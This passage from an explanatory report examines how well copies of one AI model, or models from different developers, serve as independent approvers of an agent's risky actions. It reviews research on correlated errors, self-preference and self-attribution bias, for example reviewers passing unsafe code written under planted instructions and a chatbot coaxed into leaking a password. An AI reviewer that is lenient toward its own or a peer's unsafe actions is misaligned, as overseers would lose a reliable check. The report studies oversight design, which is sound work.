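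A two-person rule avoids this harm because it requires every copy to approve, not just most of them. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of approving an improper request. A majority of three copies approves it 78.4 percent of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost always does. If every copy must approve, the request gets through 49 percent of the time with two copies and 34.3 percent with three. Unanimity is a safer way to use extra runs than voting, although it also blocks more proper requests. Neither method helps if the model always approves the request.

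Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such fixed errors are. They collected wrong answers to science and trivia questions from nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, now superseded. They then asked each model the same question 15 more times, and called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. With this pattern, φ rises as a model improves. The test is strict, because an error that recurs in 14 of the 15 runs counts as varying, even though a second copy would rarely catch it.

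Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which appears to make their errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers and keeping each model's weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This makes no direct difference to approvals, because two wrongful approvals always match. But suppose the company asks two instances to work out separately which files depend on the archive. If their answers match, that is weaker evidence that they are right when both use a reasoning mode than when neither does.

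If the company runs its reviewer twice on each test request, it can also use the results to judge whether further runs are worthwhile. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) explains how to do this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the company runs its reviewer twice on 1,000 improper requests. Both runs wrongly approve 40 of them, and just one of the two runs wrongly approves each of another 60. Each run then makes about 70 errors, and the other run catches about 30 of them, or 43 percent.

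Liu proves that such results guarantee a majority of three runs will be more accurate than one only when cases with one right answer out of two are more than twice as common as cases with none. The company had 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second, so it has no such guarantee. But a second approval would cut its wrongful approvals from about 70 to 40, at least on requests like those in the test.

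### Several checkers from one model

Zhang and Martinez (2025, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) ran an experiment closer to an approver's job. They asked seven open-weight models whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt.

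Ten judgments from one model were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the same formula, two judgments are worth between 1.04 and 1.33. Even at the lowest correlation, more runs could never raise the total above 2 independent judgments. At these correlations, a second run would repeat at least half of the first run's errors.

Several checkers can still prevent many failures, as Watts and Sokol found in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their method, one instance writes a response and several others vote on it. If too few approve, the first writes a new response. The two tests used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long superseded. They had six checkers and a stated minimum of four approvals.

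In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's next reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With the checkers, 15.6 percent of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. In the other test, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5-turbo revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 trials (22 percent). With the checkers, 3.2 percent of accepted replies revealed it. Watts and Sokol chose one prompt for each test because it often made the model fail, so the figures are a proof of concept, not typical rates.

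The mathematics test shows how a fresh context can help. GPT-4o-mini almost always solved the problem correctly until the user objected. The checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the objection, so it could not mislead them as it had misled the first instance.

In the password test, the checkers did read the attacker's message. Watts and Sokol had predicted that 2.2 percent of accepted replies would leak the password if all leaking replies were equally likely to get past a checker, and 4.2 percent if some were easier to miss than others. The actual rate was 3.2 percent. The excess over 2.2 percent fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some cases are harder for every copy. However, the paper's formula gives 2.2 percent when a reply needs at least three approvals, not four, so the tests may have been more lenient than stated.

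Watts and Sokol also prove that their method can make failures as rare as the user likes, provided some safe response is more likely to be approved than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this condition when a model has a vast number of possible responses. A single unsafe response that the checkers always approve would violate the condition.

### Raising the temperature

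The simplest way to make two copies answer differently is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable fragments of text. At a temperature of 1, it picks each fragment with the probability the model computed. At 2, the odds between any two fragments are the square root of what they were at 1.

Suppose a reviewer that writes either "approve" or "refuse" has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing an improper request at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that chance to about 3 percent. But if the reviewer is equally likely to refuse a proper request, wrongful refusals also rise to about 3 percent. The higher temperature makes the reviewer's decisions more random without giving it better grounds for refusing. The effect is harder to predict if the model reasons before it decides, because an early change in wording can alter the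 whole argument.

Evidence on high temperatures comes mainly from tasks with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, for example to write a metaphor about time. They scored how similar each model's answers were to one another in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. At a temperature of 1, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. At a temperature of 2 with *min-p sampling*, which rules out words far less probable than the most likely one, 61.2 percent of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

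These figures probably overstate how repetitive the models were. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because both answers addressed the same request. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that min-p sampling increases diversity, but they found that changing the prompt reliably increases it.

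The relevant case for the company is a reviewer that has to list reasons against a deletion. Two runs of that reviewer may well produce much the same list, and a higher temperature may not add the reason that matters. Neither study measured whether more varied answers had fewer errors in common.

### Changing the instructions or the role

Telling each copy to approach the task differently didn't work in a mathematics competition for AI systems described in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). Some runs of a model were told to try small cases first, for example, and others to work backwards from the goal. The instructions were meant to lead the runs to make different errors.

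*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which AI judges checked product data for an online shop. They decided whether a product's description supported a claim about a feature such as its color, contradicted it or left the matter open. Seven models from different developers each judged 12,726 products under three prompts. One prompt gave plain instructions, another added structure and examples, and the last assigned the model a role with systematic guidelines. Because the 21 combinations of model and prompt shared errors, they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

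Scarinci and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Each "family" in the study contains only one model, so the 0.53 directly measures how strongly the errors of two copies of a model correlate when their prompts differ.

A single configuration was right 88.0 percent of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 89.9 percent for one model with all three prompts and to 91.8 percent for three models with one prompt each. At a typical error rate of 12 percent, the two correlations imply that a judge repeats about 59 percent of another's errors if only the prompt differs, and about 42 percent if the model differs. Copies of one model with different prompts therefore share more errors than different models do, but the different models' errors were also far from independent.

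Scarinci and colleagues did not report how strongly a model's errors correlate when it runs twice under the same prompt, so we can't tell from this study how much the new prompts helped. The accuracy figures also somewhat favor the panel, because for 89 percent of the products the reference label is one the panel's majority had agreed with, and no person checked most of those labels.

Assigning roles can also fail because an instance is influenced by an answer it has already seen. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song describes an earlier pilot that gave instances of one model the roles of worker, verifier and director. The later instances could see the earlier ones' conclusions and merely confirmed them, despite their assigned roles.

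Even separately trained models may share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges built from Alibaba's Qwen model that differ only in the random seed of their training. They are not copies, because their weights differ, but their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

### Starting with a fresh context

Changing the context removes information that may have misled the first instance. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, wrote and reviewed the pieces. Some reviews took place in the session that produced the piece, and others in a new session containing only the finished piece.

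Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model reviewed the piece a second time in the original session, with its first review still in context, it scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than in a new session. A second review therefore seems to need a fresh context, though even then it was not clearly better than a single self-review.

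The first version of the paper claimed such an improvement. Song withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the findings in one batch of self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, so the batch might not be genuine model output. The remaining self-review records also lack the model's raw output, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

In the follow-up paper, the best fresh review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second fresh review caught 8 of the 94 that the first had missed, raising the total to 64. A fully independent review of the same quality would have caught about 18 to 23 of those 94, judging by how many errors the other two fresh reviews found. Replacing the second review with one by a different model raised the total further.

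The change of context also did not clearly affect which errors the model noticed. Two fresh reviews both found, on average, 52 percent of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap between a fresh review and one in the original session was 60 percent. Song cautions that the automatic scoring may have undercounted findings in English, since the planted errors were described in Korean and many of the fresh reviews were in English.

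The design also left out errors caused by the conversation that produced the piece, which are the ones a fresh context should help most to catch. Song instead had the model plant the errors in separate sessions. The experiment therefore tests whether a reviewer is less biased toward the work when it has not seen how the work was produced. It does not test whether a reviewer can catch errors that the conversation caused, as the checkers did in the mathematics test by Watts and Sokol.

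### What a second copy is good for

The low numbers of effective votes understate how much a second copy can help the company. Suppose an early message told the agent to keep every archive until an audit ends, and the agent has now been working for six hours. That message is now in the middle of a very long context. Song cites research showing that models make less use of material in the middle of a long context, and that 18 models performed worse as their inputs grew. Song puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) and the finished piece for review at 5,000 or fewer. A copy that receives only the request and the company's instructions is very unlikely to miss the rule about the audit.

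A second copy of the model can catch a simple slip, an error that someone talked the first copy into, or an error that began with a misread file name hours earlier and affected every later step. Because the two copies are equally capable, the company doesn't have to accept a weaker reviewer to get a second opinion.

Copies also make independent checks practical where people, like the nurses, would rarely find time for them. The company can program its system to open a new session for every request and withhold the agent's argument from it. In long tasks, this may prevent more harm than the benchmark results suggest, because many errors in those tasks come from the agent's context, and the benchmarks mostly consist of short questions with no earlier context.

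A fresh context can't correct a false belief from training, such as the belief that a recent full backup makes all older archives redundant. Different instructions may help if they direct the reviewer to the relevant point, for example by telling it to list the past states of the database that only this archive can restore. But somebody has to know or suspect the weakness to write that instruction.

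Giving the second instance a fresh context does not protect against an error in material that both instances need, such as a storage inventory that wrongly lists an archive as a duplicate. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but might also remember why the company created the archive.

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, argues that several instances of one model do not provide the independent verification they seem to, and that unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case may be a warning sign. This is right about errors that come from the weights, but too sweeping for errors that come from chance or from one instance's context. Agreement can also be good evidence that an answer is correct. An expert examined 100 of the products on which all 21 SynthAVE configurations had agreed and found no labels that needed correcting.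 But those configurations ran on seven different models, and products on which they all agree are probably easy to label.

Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Tan and colleagues tested a standard method that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated runs of the model disagree. They measured how often the method rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing would score 50 percent. It scored 82 to 92 percent on errors that varied between runs, but 36 to 54 percent on errors the model repeated, often worse than guessing.

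## Models judging their own work and the work of copies

A reviewer that approves a bad deletion may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed it and excused it. Running the model repeatedly can't show which happened, because the approval looks the same either way. *Self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges do, could make a copy lenient toward requests it should stop. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, that the better a model recognized its own news summaries, the more it preferred them.

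### Reviewing in the same conversation

The study closest to the company's situation is *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), named for a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation implies that the model produced it. The researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate code changes and computer actions, and varied where the action appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply.

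For one test, the researchers planted comments in code files with instructions to write something unsafe, and kept only the code changes in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve such a change when the review continued its own conversation. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. The opposite pattern was five to ten times less common.

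The bias favored bad work more than good work. On ordinary coding tasks, a change that passed its tests had a 99 percent chance of outscoring one that failed when the model rated them in a new conversation. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated its earlier reply, and to 89 percent when it rated its work in the same reply. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

Developers could easily overlook this bias. When Khullar and colleagues presented another model's code as the judge's own earlier reply, most of the effect disappeared, so a developer who tests a reviewer on stock examples would overestimate it. Developers also have a reason to review in the original conversation, because reusing the processing already done there saves money.

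A company that opens a new session for each review avoids this bias. But the experiment used a new session as its baseline, so the results don't show whether a copy in a new session is still more lenient than an unrelated model.

Song's reviews, by contrast, found about as many planted errors when they were done in the original session as in a new one. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings rather than lists of errors, so the conversation may affect how severely a model judges an error more than whether the model notices it. The two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, so this is only one possible explanation for the different results.

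### Hiding the author's name

The obvious next precaution is to withhold the author's name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the seven other models gave it. If the other models put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it put it third, the bias is two places. Because all eight models rank the same answer, a model's measured bias doesn't rise just because its answers are good.

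All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

The researchers repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with the names visible. The average bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without, so hiding the names did not reduce it.

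These rankings probably overstate the problem for an approver, which accepts or refuses a single request without comparing it with seven others. The judges' scores were less uniform. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than outside judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores everything strictly. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the outside judges were right.

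*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removed writing style as well as names. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times, and then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the source about half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Seven of the ten judges scored their own choices higher on average, but no preference remained once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge. Most of the apparent effect came from two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

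The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Choices labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. Most judges raised scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

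Khullar and colleagues had also told models who wrote a piece of code, and concluded that the statement alone made little difference. However, their ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, or 5 percent of the scale, which is not far below the effect of about 7 percent in Chae and colleagues. Ansari and colleagues used real model names, so a model's reputation could also have affected their results.

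The company should leave out the label, since doing so has no downside. Labeling every request as another model's work might make the reviewer stricter, but if the label lowered every score, the reviewer would also block more proper requests. Chae and colleagues did not test whether such a label helps a judge tell good work from bad.

### Strict criteria

Self-preference might be harmless if it affected only matters of taste, such as which of two summaries is better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether it also affects judgments on yes-or-no criteria that a computer can check. Twelve models judged whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests, and whether texts obeyed instructions such as using no commas.

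The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that a piece of work had failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own work by its rate for work from models in other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of other families.

On the code tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, and about 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models. Several judges had ratios close to 1, and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.83. On the simpler instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all the tests correctly. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, even a modest rate of passing its own gives a large ratio, so GPT-5's ratio does not mean that it usually passed its own bad code.

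Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but fell to 7 and then 0 in the easier ones. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much more of its result.

A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. A majority can outvote a lenient judge, but under a two-person rule, if one approver is lenient, only the other can stop the request.

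### Favoritism or a question the judge can't answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to this research. Most studies look for self-preference in cases where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one. But the judge got those questions wrong itself, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right, and might well choose the same wrong answer even if another model had written it.

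The control measures how likely a judge is to choose a wrong answer that it did not write. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 58 multiple-choice questions that a second model answered correctly. When Llama had to choose between the two answers, it gave its own an average probability of 65.4 percent. The researchers then replaced Llama's answers with wrong answers from other models, keeping the questions and the right answers the same. Llama had written neither of the answers it was now judging, but it still gave the wrong one an average probability of about 42 percent. The researchers count only the difference, 23.3 points, as self-preference. For each judge, they averaged the differences over the questions and tested whether the average was above zero.

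Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons across four earlier experiments. On average it accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and only 51 percent of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On news summaries like those in the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, the effect turned negative, meaning GPT-4 chose another model's inferior summary more readily than its own.

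The remaining effect is uneven. On the multiple-choice questions, 7 of 11 judges still favored their own wrong answers by a significant margin. Some preference also remained in tests of truthfulness, translation and following instructions, and it tended to be larger in larger models. The judges were older models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4, so the 10.4 percent that remained may not hold for current models.

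When the researchers kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This is some evidence that the main results don't arise simply because other models' mistakes are more obvious.

The control helps find the cause of a wrongful approval, but it doesn't make the approval any less wrongful. Llama preferred its own wrong answer with a probability of 65 percent, and the control shows that this was mostly due to gaps in its knowledge. That finding doesn't support using a copy as an approver, because the copy has the same gaps and the company still faces the full 65 percent.

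The same doubt applies to the code tests. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program, the same misunderstanding will make the program look correct when GPT-5 later predicts whether it passes a test, even if GPT-5 does not favor its own work. Grouping the programs by their difficulty for all twelve judges does not rule this out, because GPT-5 may be the only judge that finds the mistake hard to see.

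Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of hard questions by pairing answers that two other models rated nearly equal in quality. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. The baseline was how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3 percent of the time, against 42.2 percent. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored the other model's, and three were close to neutral.

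A copy may therefore judge its own model's work more harshly than anyone else's. The bias may also change direction between versions or tasks, since Claude Sonnet 5 mildly favored its own answers in the medical study. The company has to test the model it uses and retest it after an upgrade.

Yang and colleagues also reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average by making judges compare answers on five separate qualities before giving a verdict. An approver could likewise decide separately whether an archive is redundant, whether policy allows deleting it, and whether anything still depends on it.

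### Relatives and familiar text

If the company switches to a related model, some of the leniency may remain. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested four older open model families in *Who Judges Matters* (2026): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

Awuni and colleagues measured *family preference*, a model's tendency to favor answers from its own family, by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other answers would make even a fair judge appear biased, because Qwen wrote the best answers among the four model families. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed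 such a preference, with an average of 6.7 points. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for blind human judgments of quality.

They also measured how predictable each judge found each answer. On average, a judge gave fragments of text written by its own family about twice the probability it gave those from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent. They treat this result as descriptive, not causal, because some third factor might make a judge find an answer both predictable and good.

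These judges' sensitivity to answer order was a worse fault than their family preference. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that judges favor models that behave similarly to them, so a judge from a different developer may still be biased.

### Three causes and what removes them

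A copy could be too lenient because it recognizes the work as coming from its own model, finds familiar text more plausible, or shares the blind spot that produced the error. The company's available precautions affect each cause differently.

| Cause of leniency | Fresh context | Hidden author | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing its own work | Removes the cue from the conversation | Removes the label but not the style | Removes it |
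| Finding familiar text plausible | No effect | No effect | Reduces it, less so within a family |
| Sharing the blind spot | No effect, unless the context caused the error | No effect | Helps if the other model lacks the blind spot |

It is unclear how much recognition and familiarity each contribute to self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to text length and to how well a judge recognized its own output than to how predictable the text was. Awuni and colleagues found a strong link with predictability, but their judges assessed the work of related models, so they had no work of their own to recognize. In the story experiment, judges did not favor their own unlabeled choices, although those choices reflected their habits. This counts against familiarity as a complete explanation, but a familiar list of story elements may not affect a judge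 the way familiar wording does.

A fixed request form could weaken both causes. If the agent may enter only the archive's name, age, size and the systems that depend on it, the reviewer sees almost none of the agent's writing. The form would not help with a blind spot that both copies share.

### How much leniency is left

A copy that reviews in a new session, without seeing the author's name, avoids the large shifts that Khullar and colleagues found and the smaller effect of labels. Some bias can remain after both precautions, as in the medical rankings, where it was 1.22 places, or about 17 percent of the largest possible shift. With judge ability controlled for and the news summaries excluded, the judges' bias ranged from about 13 points against their own wrong answers to 23 points in favor of them.

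None of these figures measures how often a model wrongly approves a request. The code tests come closest, because they compare how often a judge passes code that failed its tests. If a reviewer approves 1 percent of improper requests from unrelated models, a ratio of 1.7 would mean that it approves 1.7 percent of those from its copies, and a ratio of 20 would mean 20 percent. The ratios include the effects of both shared blind spots and favoritism, as would an approver's overall record. But they may not apply to approvals, because predicting a test result is a different task from judging whether a deletion is allowed.

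Most of these studies are about judging the quality of text or code. Of these studies, only Khullar and colleagues tested the approval of risky acts, and they compared different conversations but did not compare copies with unrelated reviewers. Their scenarios were also short and simple, unlike an agent's six-hour session. The leniency they found did not depend on instances planning together, and whether an instance would deliberately cover for a peer is a separate question.

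The company could measure the remaining leniency. It could take 1,000 improper deletions and have its own model and an unrelated model each write a request for every deletion. Suppose a fresh copy of the company's model approves 30 of the requests its own model wrote and 10 of those the unrelated model wrote, while the unrelated model approves 12 of each. The unrelated model's equal approval rates indicate that the two sets are equally convincing, so the copy's 20 extra approvals come from leniency toward its own model's wording. A fixed form might prevent many of those. The copy's 10 approvals of the unrelated model's requests are more likely to involve chance errors or blind spots, and the company can check how many of those requests the unrelated model refused.

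## Whether a different model gives an independent check

The company could also use another developer's model as the reviewer. The two models could still make some of the same mistakes, even though it seems reasonable to expect different ones from a model with different weights and training data chosen by a different team. Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and some of their programs failed on the same inputs.

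### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this expectation on more than 350 models, using records from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

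Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrong would match a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the average pair matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

These figures somewhat overstate what the models have in common, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Students who sit the same exam also often make the same mistakes. The matching rate also doesn't measure how often both models err on the same request, which is what the company most needs to know. Still, if two models pick the same wrong answer out of nine, they have probably gone wrong for the same reason.

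Using models from different developers helped less than one might hope. On Helm, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company matched only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face questions, the same gain in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company added 6.6 and a shared architecture added 7.6.

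The researchers also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, which is closer to an approver's work. They rated 450 of the resume-job pairs by hand and measured how much each model's ratings differed from the human ones. For models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation is an artifact, because when a human rating is wrong, all the models seem to err in the same direction.

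The finding about accuracy is the most troubling one for a company that wants two good approvers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached it too, with a different measure. They started from an existing formula based on how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong in 82 percent of cases by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement makes any two good models look alike. The formula corrects for this:

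similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in 91 percent of cases, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A pair that agrees only as often as chance predicts scores 0, and an identical pair scores 1. Goel and colleagues adapted the formula to multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every answer, not just its top choice. For two approvers who have the same error rate and only say yes or no, the similarity equals φ.

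Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise mainly because good models have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all commercial models are.

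Models were also more lenient when grading similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate. Presumably a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, even when another developer's model wrote them.

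### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel, which was worth 2.18 effective votes, shows how shared errors affect a joint decision. Its nine judges were models from 2024 or 2025: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair for an earlier project, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

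The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

Kohli then simulated nine independent judges. Each simulated judge confused the same labels as its real counterpart and had the same error rate at each level of difficulty (easy, medium and hard), but made its errors at random. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, 22 percentage points above the real majority.

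Kohli used the simulation, which includes item difficulty, to estimate that differences in difficulty account for about 7 percent of the shortfall, or 13.5 percent with a finer difficulty scale. This need not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who traced joint failure to differences in difficulty, because the two measure difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's θ would depend on how often models get it wrong, so an item that is easy for people can still be hard for nearly every model. The result suggests that these models share weaknesses that people don't have.

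Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges agreed on the label for 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that the error rate would have been about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent. A two-person rule also relies on unanimity, and agreement between two judges can hardly be more reliable than agreement among nine.

Some of the supposed errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the correct label. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. In another test, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, with the right choice fixed in advance. Their average error correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.39 in the main test. Rewording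 the instructions made almost no difference, and having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

In the main test, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same developer than between judges from different developers. The correlation was 0.44 for both the OpenAI pair and the Meta pair, and it averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Two same-developer pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the gap was about twice as large in the chatbot test. But each of the three most correlated pairs in the main test combined models from different developers.

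| Pair | φ | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (the most alike) | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (same family) | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Average pair from different families | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout (the least alike) | 0.16 | 1.72 |

These correlations and the judges' error rates imply that Gemini repeated about 74 percent of Claude's errors but only about 43 percent of Llama 4 Scout's. Gemini would therefore have been a much better second check for a company already using Llama 4 Scout than for one using Claude, and neither company could have predicted this from the developers' names.

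Kohli did not test two copies of any model, so the panel can't show how much a company gains by replacing a copy with a different model.

### How much more independent people are

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli made the estimate from the same hundred labels per item, drawing ten at random for each item and treating them as the votes of ten people. Those figures correspond to a φ between 0.08 and 0.16, so two people would be worth 1.7 to 1.85 votes.

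This comparison favors people because their own answers determine which label counts as correct. If nearly everyone misreads a sentence, the misreading becomes the correct label, and the few who read it properly are marked wrong. An error that most people share therefore can't show up in the human data.

The size of this effect follows from the formula for φ. One of Kohli's three sets of sentences has only two possible labels. For people, θ is the share who disagree with the majority, so on that set it can't exceed 0.5. Then θ² is never more than 0.5 × θ, and the average of θ² is at most 0.5*p*. Since φ is the average of θ² minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*),

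φ ≤ (0.5 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

which is below 0.5 for any error rate. People could share every prejudice there is and still not exceed this limit. It doesn't apply to the models, because someone else set their answer key. With three labels, the same argument puts the limit for people just below two-thirds.

The sampling is also a problem because each simulated person answers one item with one annotator's label and the next item with another's. This gives a reasonable average for two strangers, but it hides pairs who think alike, as two administrators who learned their job in the same department might. The nurses' errors in the 2026 trial were more correlated than those of the average pair of judges on Kohli's panel, although the experienced nurses' errors were far less correlated.

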